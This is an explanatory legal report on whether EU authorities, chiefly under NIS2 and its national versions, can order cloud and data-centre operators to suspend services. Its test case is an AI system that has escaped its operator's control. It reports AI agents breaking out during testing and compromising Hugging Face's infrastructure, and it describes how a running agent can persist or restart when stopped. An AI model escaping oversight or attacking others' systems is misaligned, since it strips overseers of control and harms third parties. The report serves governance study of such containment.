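# Could the European Union Order Cloud and Data-Centre Operators to Suspend Services in an Emergency?

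## What would an order to stop a data centre involve, and who could give it?

The term "compute provider" covers cloud operators, which rent out computing capacity from a large shared pool of machines over the internet, and data-centre operators, which rent out the space, power and network connections for IT equipment. Much of the European economy depends on these companies. In 2025, 53% of enterprises in the European Union bought cloud services, up from 18% in 2014, and among large firms the share was above 80%, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Many AI developers also depend on compute providers, because the most advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place and few developers own that many.

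A suspension order is a binding order from a public authority to temporarily stop providing a service, either entirely or to one customer. Several EU emergency laws might provide the power to issue one. NIS2 deals with cybersecurity, the Digital Services Act with online platforms, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act with supply crises and the Chips Act with semiconductor shortages. Whether any of them would support an order against a compute provider depends on their wording, which legislators mostly wrote with other emergencies in mind.

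The question gained some urgency in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out to the open internet and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In Perez's account, no public authority ordered anyone to switch anything off.

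### Laws written against interruption

Most EU crisis law exists to keep services running. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) defines "security" as the ability of systems to resist events that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data and services. An event that does compromise one of these is an "incident", so an outage counts as one. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has a similar purpose. According to EUR-Lex, the Union's official legal database, the Act's aims include the free movement of goods, services and people in a crisis and the availability of essential goods and services.

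Newer proposals have similar aims. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed in June 2026, would help to triple the Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It cites, among other concerns, the risk that a decision taken outside Europe could cut European users off from their cloud services.

This slant exists because, where hospitals and banks rent their computing, losing it is itself an emergency, and the authorities' job is to restore it. A suspension order deals with the opposite case, in which the service is working and the danger comes from letting it continue. Existing laws may still allow such an order, because legislators sometimes draft a power broadly enough to cover cases they never considered. Whether they did so here depends on the operative text.

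### Five places to stop a computation

An AI system running in a data centre depends on a stack of things, and different companies control different parts of it.

The European Commission distinguishes several kinds of data-centre operator, which control different parts of a site. A colocation operator sells space, security, network access, power and cooling to customers who install and manage their own servers. It can cut the power to a customer's equipment, but it doesn't run the software on it. An enterprise data-centre operator manages everything from the building to the IT services. Very large cloud companies, or hyperscalers (the Commission names Amazon, Microsoft and Google), may own their buildings or rent space in someone else's. All of these operators get electricity through a grid company, which is the local distribution operator for smaller sites and the high-voltage transmission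 operator for the largest.

Cutting the power is the crudest way to stop a data centre, because it shuts down every customer whose equipment shares the same supply. Perez adds that it halts only the machines on that site and may corrupt the logs investigators would need to work out what happened.

The network is the next layer up. Telecoms companies control the lines into the building, and the data-centre operator often controls the connections inside it. Disconnecting a server leaves it running but isolated, which may be enough if the harm comes from what the system does to other people's computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists networks, data centres and power among the things an advanced AI system needs to survive. It sorts the possible responses to a system that actively resists human control into three classes of rising severity. The second includes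 shutting down networks and denying access to computing, while the third includes shutting off power and accepts catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse.

The next layer is the cloud platform, the software a cloud company uses to assign machines to its customers. Only the cloud company controls it. Switching off the platform for a whole region would stop the AI system there, along with every other customer's services, such as payroll and email.

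An order could also target one customer's account, which is much narrower than stopping a whole data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rated closing an account as highly feasible, because providers control both the hardware and the software that manages access to it, and they already close accounts routinely. At the time, providers could not block one particular AI model within an account without inspecting the customer's code or data, though Heim and colleagues thought that some technical work might change this. Until it does, a provider ordered to block a particular model would have to either inspect the customer's code or data or close the whole account.

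The last layer is the AI model itself, which the company that runs it can stop from producing output. Perez divides an AI agent into a model, which generates instructions, and a program, which carries them out, for example by sending an email or making a purchase. The two ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms. The program may still carry out instructions it has already received after the model stops, and it can restart on another server if someone shuts down the one it is using. Perez identifies six points at which someone could intervene in a running agent and concludes that stopping it at any one of them leaves part of the system running. These points divide the system somewhat differently from the five layers above. Stopping an agent at any point also doesn't recall messages or payments it has already sent.

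"Stopping a data centre" can mean anything from closing one account to cutting power to a whole building. Closing an account harms fewer bystanders than shutting down the building, but the authority has to know which account to close. A compute provider may control the building, the platform and the accounts, or only one of these, and an order achieves nothing if it is addressed to a company that doesn't control the target.

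The legal categories follow this division only roughly. NIS2 treats cloud computing services and data centre services separately, and a company can provide one without the other. Under its preamble, as printed in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the term "data centre service" does not cover in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. An AI developer would therefore not be a data centre service provider just because it ran its own servers in its own building.

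### Who makes EU law and who applies it

The EU can act only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties. Lawyers call such a power a competence, and its limits are contested wherever national security is involved.

The Union legislates mainly by regulation and directive. Under Article 288 of the consolidated Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012), a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, so a company can read its duties in the regulation itself. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods. Each state writes the directive into national law, so a company has to look there for its duties and its supervisor's powers. NIS2 is a directive, while the Digital Services Act, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act and the Chips Act are regulations. If the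 power to stop a service comes from a directive, an official in Dublin will invoke it under Irish law and one in Berlin under German law, and the two laws may be worded differently.

New legislation is too slow for most emergencies. An implementing act, a binding decision that applies an EU law already in force, is quicker. Member states are mainly responsible for putting EU law into effect, as EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* explains, but a law that needs uniform conditions across the Union can empower the Commission or, in specific and justified cases, the Council to adopt implementing acts. When the Commission drafts one, a committee of member-state representatives examines it. An implementing act can do only what the underlying law permits, so whether one could order a data centre to stop depends on the text of that law.

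Several institutions share the work:

- The Commission, the Union's executive, drafts legislation and enforces EU law. Some regulations let it deal with companies directly.
- The Council consists of ministers from the national governments. It is easy to confuse with the European Council of heads of state or government, which sets the general political direction, as Oxford University Press' *Summary of the EU institutions* lays out. The Council adopts and amends legislation together with the elected Parliament; the European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?* calls the two "co-legislators".
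- National authorities do most of the daily supervision. The body that a member state puts in charge of companies under a given EU law is the competent authority for that law.
- Courts review the results. A company that objects to a binding act of the Commission or the Council can ask the Union's courts in Luxembourg to annul it, while a challenge to a national authority's order normally goes to a national court. The Court of Justice has the last word on what EU law means.

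Member states also have laws that do not derive from EU law, such as those on policing, and a government that needed to act quickly might well use those first.

### Five questions to put to any such law

Emergency powers that look alike in a headline can differ a great deal in what they permit. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. Whom can the order address? A law about online platforms or chip factories may not reach a company that rents out servers.
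2. What must have happened first? Some powers require a breach of a rule, others a harm or a shortage.
3. Who decides? It may be a regulator or a minister, or the governments of the member states voting together.
4. What can the order require? An authority that may demand information, or a repair, may still have no power to demand a halt.
5. What follows a refusal? The answer may be nothing at all, or a fine, or officials at the door.

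Perez asks four similar questions of any power to stop a machine: what means exist, who has the authority, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. An American case that Perez describes shows how such questions apply. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive against Anthropic, an AI developer. The directive was addressed to Anthropic as the company running the models, and no compute provider was involved. The trigger was disputed. The government pointed to a known way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that no one had shown any harm. The directive itself remains unpublished. It required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which went well beyond the wording of the order.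 The company complied under protest, so the case does not answer the fifth question.

Whether a data centre can be ordered to stop often depends on who has the power to give the order, as two Korean laws that Perez compares show. Under the older law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown of an intelligent information service to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to object. Under the newer one, in force since January 2026, a minister can order an AI company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation has found that the company breached its duties. Only the older law would therefore apply if a system were dangerous but everyone involved had followed the rules.

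The fifth question is easy to neglect because companies often cooperate. When the Conficker worm spread from late 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation can work for a long time, but it fails if a company whose help is indispensable refuses.

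### A case to try the laws on

Suppose that an AI system has escaped its operator's control. It runs on servers that the operator has rented and paid for from a US-owned cloud company, which has not been hacked. The company's main establishment in the Union, where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions, is in Ireland. The data centres running the system are in Germany and Finland.

Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of "out of control": nobody controls the system any longer, and regaining control would be enormously expensive or impossible. The case here is less severe, or perhaps just at an earlier stage, because the system still runs on identifiable machines that a cloud company can turn off. If the law can't deal with this case, it is unlikely to be able to deal with a system that has copied itself around the world.

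The American ownership is typical. According to the European Commission, three companies from outside the Union hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. The spread over three member states is meant to separate where the company makes its decisions from where its machines are.

Here the cloud company is providing the service it sold to a customer who has paid, and its own systems have not been hacked. This rules out two easier cases. If the bill were unpaid or the credit card stolen, the provider could close the account as an ordinary commercial matter. If the provider had been attacked, laws on cyber incidents would clearly apply.

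The cloud company might act without an order. Heim and colleagues point out that compute providers can enforce their terms of service, and a company that believed the warnings could close the account within the hour. A suspension order matters when the company hesitates. It may doubt the evidence, which it can't easily check without reading its customer's data, or it may fear a claim for breach of contract. The account may also run something that other people rely on, and the company may not want responsibility for switching that off.

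## What can a cybersecurity authority order under NIS2?

If the cloud company hesitates to suspend a service, its cybersecurity supervisor is the obvious authority to turn to. NIS2 lets the supervisor suspend a company's licence or certificate, but cloud companies usually need neither to operate. The supervisor can also issue binding instructions about incidents. The wording of this power doesn't mention shutting down services, but it is probably broad enough to cover an order to close one customer's account, at least where that customer's system threatens other people's computers.

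A supervisor's powers depend partly on the company's size. Under NIS2, a cloud or data-centre operator is an essential entity if it is larger than a medium-sized company, a limit it passes at 250 employees at the latest. Medium-sized operators are normally important entities, which are subject to a lighter regime. In January 2026 the Commission proposed raising the threshold for essential entities, with 750 employees as one of the new figures, according to Schreiber (2026). The largest cloud companies would remain essential, but a smaller colocation firm that is essential today might move into the lighter regime.

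### From a warning to a suspended licence

Article 32(4) lists nine powers over essential entities that each member state must give its cybersecurity authority. Several are of little use for suspending a service, such as the powers to issue a warning, make a company publish details of its infringements, or appoint a monitoring officer for a fixed period. Only points (b) and (c) come close to a power to suspend services.

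Point (b) covers binding instructions. The authority can tell the company to take measures "necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", and can set deadlines for carrying them out and reporting back. It can also order the company to fix a deficiency or an infringement. As worded, the provision doesn't require a finding that the company broke a rule before the authority gives an instruction about an incident, so the authority could instruct the cloud company in the running case even though it has done nothing wrong.

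Point (c) lets the authority order a company to cease conduct that infringes the directive. This power resembles a stop order more than any other on the list does, but renting servers to a paying customer doesn't infringe the directive. The authority would first have to show that the company had neglected a security duty, perhaps by ignoring a warning about what the customer's system was doing.

Paragraph 5 applies once such measures have proved ineffective. The authority then sets a deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can temporarily suspend "a certification or authorisation" for some or all of the company's relevant services, or ask the body that issued it, or a court, to do so. It can also ask the responsible body or court to temporarily bar the chief executive or legal representative from managing the company. Both measures end as soon as the company complies.

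Suppose the Irish authority instructs the cloud company to close the account and the company refuses. The authority sets a deadline of noon the next day, and the company misses it. The authority may now suspend the company's licence or certificate, if it has one, and ask a court to bar its chief executive from that role, but the AI system is still running.

Recital 133 of the preamble, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital NIS2 133*, describes suspensions and management bans as a last resort, for use only after the authority has exhausted the other relevant enforcement measures. The authority also has to weigh how severe the infringement was and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. These limits are sensible when punishing a company for poor security, but they make paragraph 5 slow to use in an emergency.

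Before adopting any enforcement measure, the authority must normally send the company its preliminary findings and give it a reasonable time to comment. Article 32(8) makes an exception where waiting would impede immediate action to prevent or respond to an incident. Without this exception, a binding instruction would be nearly useless against a system that can do damage within hours. The authority must substantiate the urgency, and it must still give the company detailed reasons and respect its rights of defence.

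The authority must also consider the factors in paragraph 7, including the seriousness and duration of the infringement, the damage caused, and the company's cooperation. Most of these concern companies that have broken a rule, so they fit poorly when an authority wants help from a company that hasn't. The urgent exception covers only action against incidents. An authority that can't point to a current or imminent incident can neither issue the instruction nor use the fast procedure.

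Article 33 gives the authority fewer powers over important entities. The authority can supervise them only when it has evidence or an indication of a breach. It can still issue binding instructions, but Article 33 omits the phrase about preventing or remedying an incident. It also omits the monitoring officer, the suspension and the management ban. If a small colocation firm housed the AI system's servers, the authority's minimum powers under the directive would be much weaker.

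### What a refusal could cost

Article 34 requires member states to set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least EUR 10 million or 2% of the group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of EUR 100 billion, the calculation is

EUR 100 billion × 0.02 = EUR 2 billion.

That is the lowest ceiling a member state may set. The state may choose a higher one, and the authority may impose a fine far below it. If the company were only an important entity, the lowest ceiling would be 1.4% of turnover, or EUR 1.4 billion.

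The EUR 2 billion ceiling applies only to breaches of Article 21, on managing security risks, and Article 23, on reporting incidents. Refusing a binding instruction is not in itself such a breach. Article 36 leaves the penalties for other breaches to the member states, provided they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Article 34(6) allows but doesn't oblige member states to introduce periodic penalty payments that build up until an infringement stops. A cloud company that refused to close an account would therefore face the 2% ceiling only if its refusal also broke a security or reporting duty, or if national law went further than the directive.

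The threat of a fine this large would persuade most companies to comply, but the fine itself comes only after a company has disobeyed. The threat works much less well on a company that believes the order is unlawful and expects to win in court than on one that is weighing its legal risks.

### A suspension with nothing to suspend

The suspension in paragraph 5 takes away a permission, which makes sense for a bank or an airline because neither can lawfully operate without one. Cloud companies are different because Article 4 of the e-Commerce Directive, an EU law from 2000, forbids member states from requiring prior authorisation for an "information society service". That term means a service normally provided for pay, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's individual request.

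Cloud computing falls within that definition because NIS2 defines a cloud computing service as a kind of "digital service" and takes its definition of a digital service from the EU law that defines information society services. Member states can still apply general licensing rules that don't single out online services, such as an ordinary trade registration. But they can't create a licence specifically for cloud services, so the authority normally has none to suspend.

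Colocation is less clear. NIS2 defines a data centre service separately, as one involving structures that house, connect and operate IT equipment, including power supply and cooling, and the definition doesn't include the word "digital". Supplying a customer with floor space and electricity is hard to describe as a service provided at a distance by electronic means, so the e-Commerce Directive probably doesn't stop a member state from licensing colocation. Other EU rules on services limit when it may do so.

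Data centres do need other permits, for construction and often for the emissions of their backup generators. An authority might try to suspend one of these, but paragraph 5 refers to an authorisation "concerning" the company's relevant services, and a generator permit concerns emissions. A cloud group may also hold a permit for another digital business, such as issuing qualified electronic signatures. Suspending that permit would interrupt the signature business but not the rental of servers.

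Certificates are more common than licences, and many cloud companies hold security certificates because their customers ask for them. Chambers' *Hacking NIS2* reports that Belgium requires essential entities to undergo regular conformity assessments. A Belgian authority may therefore well find a certificate it can suspend. The company would then struggle to win contracts that require one and to prove that it meets its security duties, but its data centres could keep operating.

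This might change if certificates became compulsory. Under Article 24, the Commission can require particular categories of essential entities to obtain a European cybersecurity certificate. If it did so for cloud providers, a provider with a suspended certificate would arguably be infringing the directive for as long as it kept operating, and the authority could try ordering it to cease under Article 32(4)(c). But the Commission would first have to find that cybersecurity was insufficient, assess the impact, consult, and allow time for implementation, which it couldn't do in the middle of an emergency.

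### When does a runaway system cause an "incident"?

The remaining power is the binding instruction, which an authority can issue only to prevent or remedy an incident, meaning an event that compromises data or services. In the running case, the customer's files are where the customer put them and the cloud company's servers are working normally, so on these facts alone the cloud company has had no incident.

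Someone other than the cloud company may have had an incident, though. The directive's definition of an incident covers services "offered by, or accessible via" network and information systems and doesn't specify whose systems. If the AI system has changed the passwords and locked out its operator, the operator's data and services are no longer available to the operator. That looks like an incident even if the cloud company's equipment is working normally. If the AI system breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital has had an incident. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face would count too, since the agents compromised its infrastructure. If the agents had been running on a European cloud, an authority wanting to end the incident at its source would have had good reason to instruct the company hosting them rather than Hugging Face.

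Some dangerous behaviour would still fall outside the definition of an incident. An AI system might persuade people to harm themselves, or help someone design a pathogen, without compromising the security of any data or services. The authority would then have no incident to act on under NIS2, however grave the consequences. A system that has escaped its operator's control could do harm with or without such a compromise.

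The authority can act before any harm occurs, because point (b) covers measures to prevent an incident as well as to remedy one. In recital 105 of the preamble, the European Union describes a proactive approach that should enable authorities to stop cyber threats from "materialising into incidents". An AI system that can break into computers and that nobody controls is plausibly such a threat.

But the measure must be "necessary", and the directive doesn't specify how likely an incident has to be. The measure would be easy to justify if a system were already probing other companies' networks, but harder if it had only stopped obeying its operator, since it might or might not go on to attack.

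The authority can gather evidence using the supervisory powers in Article 32(2), which include inspections, security scans, ad hoc audits, and requests for access to data and documents. These powers exist to check the cloud company's own security. It is doubtful whether they let officials read the data a customer has stored with the company, which may be the evidence they need.

The authority might not hear about the problem from the cloud company. Article 23 requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. This duty applies only if the incident significantly affects the company's own services, so a company whose cloud platform is running smoothly has no duty to report. The preamble encourages companies to report threats but does not require it.

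### Containing an incident by switching something off

Another objection is that NIS2 enforces duties meant to keep services secure and available, so it may not support an order to suspend them. Under Article 32(1), enforcement measures relate to "the obligations laid down in this Directive". For compute providers, the main obligation is to manage risks to the systems they use to provide their services. Article 21 lists ten minimum elements of this, including backups, disaster recovery, supply-chain security and staff training. The list does not include a duty to turn away a dangerous customer. On a narrow reading, a company that keeps such a customer's servers secure and online is doing what the directive requires, and an order to switch them off would itself reduce availability.

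Article 21 also contains the best reply, because one of its ten elements is "incident handling", which Article 6(8) defines to include actions that aim to "contain" an incident. Containment usually reduces availability. When ransomware gets into a company's network, the standard response is to disconnect the infected machines before it spreads, even though their users can no longer work. If incident handling includes isolating a machine, an instruction about how to handle an incident can presumably require that isolation.

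The duty also extends beyond the company's own customers, because Article 21(1) requires companies to prevent or limit the harm that incidents cause to their customers and to "other services". This wording supports the case for a broad power. A company that knows its servers are being used to attack someone else's service, and could end the attack by closing an account but doesn't, is arguably failing in that duty. Recital 103 likewise refers to an obligation on companies to take "appropriate and immediate measures" against significant cyber threats. A recital can't create a duty that the articles lack, and this one concerns the company's own customers, but courts do use recitals to interpret unclear wording.

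On this reading, an order to disconnect particular servers until the attack stops is ordinary incident response, and an order to close the account that controls them goes only slightly further. By the same reasoning, an authority could tell a colocation operator to unplug a customer's network cables.

The structure of Article 32 suggests that an authority cannot use an instruction under paragraph 4 to stop a whole cloud region. Paragraph 5 allows suspension only after an earlier measure has failed and a deadline has been missed, and the legislators described it as a last resort. Those protections would have little purpose if an authority could stop an entire service under paragraph 4.

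A defender of the broad reading could answer that the two paragraphs serve different purposes. Paragraph 5 pressures a disobedient company by removing its permission to trade, whereas an instruction deals with the technical source of an incident. This argument is convincing for an order that covers one account or a rack of servers. It is much less convincing for an order that takes thousands of unrelated customers offline, which would have the effect of a suspension without its safeguards. Enforcement measures must also be proportionate, and such an order would be hard to justify unless the authority could show that nothing narrower would work. The authority could perhaps show this if the AI system had spread across many accounts and nobody could tell which ones.

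NIS2 therefore probably gives authorities a narrow power to order suspensions. An authority has a good argument for ordering an operator to isolate an identified customer whose system is attacking others or is about to, but a weak one for ordering it to cut power to a building. A company could object that no article mentions switching off a customer and that authorities need a clear legal basis for orders that damage a business, and a court could agree.

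### What Germany, Italy and Belgium did with the power

The directive lets national legislators settle the doubt. Authorities must have "at least" the powers in Article 32(4), and Article 5 allows member states to adopt provisions that ensure a higher level of cybersecurity, as long as they comply with other EU law. Neither article prevents a member state from expressly allowing its authority to order a cloud provider to suspend a service. Germany and Italy did not include an explicit power of this kind in the enforcement powers they adopted under NIS2.

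Germany's version is in some ways narrower than the directive. Under § 61(6) of the government's draft, printed by the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament), the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) can order measures needed to prevent or remedy a security incident, but only measures under § 30, the German counterpart of Article 21. The BSI therefore has to present an order as something the company's own risk-management duty already requires, even if another measure would end the incident. This makes the argument from "incident handling" more important in Germany than elsewhere. The BSI normally consults the relevant sector's supervisor first, but may skip this if the danger is imminent.

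The BSI has even less power over suspension. If an essential entity ignores an order and the deadline passes, the BSI can inform the sector's supervisor, which can suspend the permit it granted under that sector's law. The supervisor may do so only as a last resort and only if the suspension has some connection with the order. This could work for an electricity company, but a cloud provider has no such permit, so the BSI would have no supervisor to inform.

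The Bundestag passed the law on 13 November 2025. The amendments listed in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025) do not change the government's draft of § 61. The German law is stricter than the directive in one respect, because *§ 62 BSIG 2025*, reproduced by LexMea, also lets the BSI take the § 61 measures against an important entity once facts suggest that it is neglecting its duties.

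When German legislators wanted the BSI to be able to interfere with a running service, they said so explicitly. Under § 16 of the new law, it can order telecoms providers to redirect traffic, or to send commands that remove a named piece of malware from affected systems. Objections to orders to remove malware don't suspend them. § 61 contains no such rule, so a company's legal challenge puts an order on hold, as is generally the case in Germany, unless the BSI separately declares the order immediately enforceable and justifies doing so. If the BSI tried to read a shutdown power into § 61, a court would probably notice the contrast with § 16.

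The BSI can impose penalty payments to enforce its orders, but § 63 caps each at EUR 100,000, which a group with an annual turnover of EUR 100 billion takes in about every half minute. The BSI can impose the penalty repeatedly until the company complies, but a company of that size could afford to hold out for a week.

Italy went further in its decree, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2024). Article 37(4) lets the national cybersecurity agency give companies binding instructions to avoid or remedy an incident. It doesn't limit the instructions to a company's risk-management duties, and it covers important entities as well as essential ones. Companies normally get at least fifteen days to comment before an enforcement order, but the decree's hearing rule doesn't list these instructions. If a company ignores an instruction, the agency issues a formal notice to comply. The fifteen days apply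 to that notice, unless the delay would prevent immediate action against an incident.

Italian law also closes the gap in the directive's rules on fines by penalising disobedience of an instruction itself. The maximum fine is EUR 10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for essential entities the minimum is one twentieth of the maximum. The group with EUR 100 billion in turnover would therefore face a fine of between EUR 100 million and EUR 2 billion. The agency can also bar managers itself, although the directive requires only that it be able to ask another body or a court to do so.

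As under the directive, the Italian agency can suspend a certificate or authorisation relating to an essential entity's services if the entity ignores a notice. The decree gives it no power to suspend the service itself. An Italian official who wanted a cloud company to switch something off would do better to start from Article 37(4), because its wording is open and the fine for refusing is heavy.

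Published guides describe a similar system in Belgium. The national authority, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, issues "binding mitigation measures and corrective orders", according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. The authority explains in *The NIS2 law* that sanctions follow an inspection and range from warnings to fines. Its *Administrative Measures and Fines under NIS2* (2024) adds that the authority must tell a company in advance that it intends to impose a sanction, give its reasons, and let the company defend itself. The word "mitigation" could support an argument that isolating a customer is permissible, but it leaves open how far a measure may go.

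Some governments seem to have concluded that supervising companies' security isn't enough. A 2026 German bill argues that precautions within one's own IT systems don't protect sufficiently against large-scale attacks, and that the BSI and the federal police need additional ways to stop them. Poland has a separate crisis power, the protective order, which is discussed later with other national shutdown laws.

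Ireland's version matters most in the running case because the cloud company has its main establishment there. The Irish cyber agency's guide, *NIS 2 Enforcement and Penalties*, sets out the directive's minimum powers, from warnings to the suspension of a certificate or authorisation after a missed deadline. None of these powers is an order to stop a service. Unless Irish law adds one, Irish officials would have to rely on a binding instruction, and on a court accepting that closing a customer's account can be a way to prevent an incident.

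## Which country's authority decides, and can it reach a foreign-owned cloud?

NIS2 gives each cloud company a single supervisor for the whole Union. In the running case this is the Irish authority, although the AI system runs in Germany and Finland. German and Finnish authorities can give orders to local firms that supply the building, the power or the network, but under NIS2 they can give orders to the cloud company only when another authority asks them to. American ownership doesn't exempt the company from these rules. A bigger obstacle is that Ireland had still not written the directive into national law in August 2026.

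### One supervisor per company

Article 26 of the European Union's directive normally puts a company under the jurisdiction of the member state where it has its establishment. Telecoms providers fall under every state where they provide services. Cloud and data-centre operators, like search engines and a few other digital businesses, fall only under the state of their main establishment, which a three-step test identifies:

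1. It is the state where the company predominantly takes its decisions about managing cybersecurity risks.
2. If nobody can determine that state, or the company takes those decisions outside the Union, it is the state where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations.
3. If that is unclear too, it is the state where the company has its largest establishment in the Union by number of employees.

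The first step may not settle the question for a US-owned company. Suppose its security chiefs work in Seattle and its Dublin office adapts their policies for Europe. The company can argue that the Dublin office makes the European decisions, but an official can reply that the office only passes them on. If the decisions are made in Seattle, the second step is to find where the company monitors its systems and responds to attacks. Large cloud companies often spread this work in shifts around the world, so the answer may depend on which EU country has the most of the company's employees. A company with 4,000 employees in Dublin and 5,000 in Munich would then come under Germany's authority.

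An authority that had to act quickly would probably rely on the company's own registration. Article 27 required cloud and data-centre operators to give their national authority, by 17 January 2025, the location of their main establishment, the member states they served and their internet address ranges. ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, keeps a registry of these companies that other national authorities can consult, but national authorities don't send it the address ranges. A Finnish official who traces an attack to an internet address therefore can't use the registry to identify the provider, but can usually find it in public address databases.

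The location of a cloud company's servers doesn't by itself determine which country's authority is responsible. Under the preamble, as printed in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the presence and use of network and information systems in a place do not in themselves make it the main establishment. This is sensible for ordinary supervision, because a cloud company can move a customer's work between countries in minutes and its supervisor would otherwise change each time.

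It is less clear how the rule applies to a corporate group. Italy's cybersecurity agency applies it to each legal entity separately, according to Bird & Bird's *NIS2* (2026). Some companies in Italy had not registered because a sister company elsewhere in the Union took most of the cybersecurity decisions, and they had until 28 February 2026 to register. If Germany took the same view, a German subsidiary that ran the cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt could answer to the German authority, the BSI, even if its security policy was set in Dublin. But the preamble says the choice between a branch and a subsidiary is not decisive, which gives a group some basis for insisting on one supervisor. DLA Piper (2025) found it unclear whether a group could assign the management duties under NIS2 to one company or needed a responsible body in each. An authority would have to know which rule applied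 before it could hold managers to account for a refusal.

### Companies with no office in the Union

A cloud company that serves European customers without an establishment in the Union must name a representative in one of the member states where it offers services. That state then has jurisdiction over the company, and its authority can deal with the representative instead of the company but can still take legal action against the company.

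If the company does not name a representative, any member state where it provides services may take legal action against it for infringing the directive, so it could face action from as many as 27 states instead of one.

This provision is of limited use in an emergency. It covers legal action over infringements, and it is doubtful whether a state could use it to order an account closed when the company's only infringement was failing to name a representative. A company with no European office may also have little that a court can seize, although it may have servers in Europe. For example, a firm in Singapore could rent racks in Frankfurt without having an establishment in Germany. The German authorities would then do better to approach the owner of the building.

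### What Germany and Finland can reach on their own

The same approach might work against the cloud company in the running case. If it rents space from a German colocation firm, the BSI supervises that firm because its main establishment is in Germany. Germany also has jurisdiction over the telecoms companies whose lines run into the building, because they provide services in Germany, and over the local grid company, because it is established there. Finland has the same jurisdiction over Finnish firms.

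None of these firms can close the AI system's account. They can only cut off equipment, connections or power that other customers also depend on, and NIS2 offers weak support for an order that broad.

The rule on main establishments therefore lets the authorities closest to the machines give orders only to firms with crude means of suspending services, while the company that can suspend them precisely answers to an authority in another country.

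Germany and Finland also have powers outside NIS2. NIS2 preserves their responsibility for national security and for maintaining law and order, and the e-Commerce Directive lets a member state restrict an online service from another member state under certain conditions. Later sections cover both.

### How one authority asks another for help

Germany can ask Ireland to get the account closed, because Article 37 of NIS2 allows one competent authority to request supervisory or enforcement measures from another. The Irish authority would then instruct the company, which could close the account remotely in both countries at once.

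If the company refused and officials had to enter the building in Frankfurt, the Irish authority could in turn ask the BSI to act. Article 26(5) allows a state that receives such a request to take measures against a cloud company that provides services or has systems on its territory, but only within the limits of the request. If Ireland asked for an inspection, Germany couldn't treat that as permission to disconnect the servers.

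Article 26(5) doesn't require the request to come from the supervising state. On a literal reading, Finland could ask Germany to act against the company while Germany asked the same of Finland, and both could then proceed without Ireland. A court would probably reject this reading, because the preamble says that only one member state should have jurisdiction over a cloud company, and two other states could bypass that state whenever they disagreed with it.

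An authority that receives a substantiated request must help in proportion to its own resources. It can refuse on three grounds:

- It lacks the competence to provide the help.
- The help would be disproportionate to its supervisory tasks.
- The request would involve disclosing information, or doing something, contrary to its country's essential interests in national security, public security or defence.

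Closing one account would rarely threaten Ireland's essential interests. Ireland might have a better case for refusing to stop a whole cloud region, for instance if its own emergency services depended on it. It is harder to predict whether Ireland could refuse a request as disproportionate, because that test compares the help with the authority's supervisory tasks, not with the harm the requesting country faces. An Irish official could argue that disconnecting a paying customer is not a supervisory task. The requesting country could reply that Article 37 expressly covers enforcement measures as well as supervisory ones.

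Before refusing, the Irish authority must consult the other authorities concerned. If one of the member states asks, it must also consult the Commission and ENISA, but neither can overrule it. Article 37 sets no deadline for an answer, which may be its most serious weakness in an emergency, because the authority could delay for days without formally refusing and so without triggering the duty to consult. Germany could in principle take Ireland to the Court of Justice for neglecting its duties, but the case would last much longer than the emergency.

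If Ireland acts, it must inform and consult the German and Finnish authorities about "the supervisory and enforcement measures taken". The word "taken" suggests that consultation can follow an urgent order. The three countries can also agree on joint supervisory actions. Under a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, however, member states should not impose enforcement measures or penalties more than once for the same conduct.

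### Ireland has no NIS2 law yet

All this assumes the Irish authority has powers to use. The directive required every member state to adopt a national law implementing it by 17 October 2024. According to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*, the Commission sent formal notices to Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands on 28 November 2024 and reasoned opinions on 7 May 2025. It then referred all four to the Court of Justice and asked for financial sanctions. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reported the referral on 8 July 2026.

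Matheson's *Cyberattacks are an imminent threat during Ireland's EU Presidency* (2026) notes that the Irish government had listed its National Cyber Security Bill for priority publication that summer. The bill was still going through the legislative process on 24 August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (2026). The Netherlands had adopted its law by then. The insurance broker Aon estimated that Ireland could owe about EUR 2.8 million, plus daily penalties for as long as the delay lasts.

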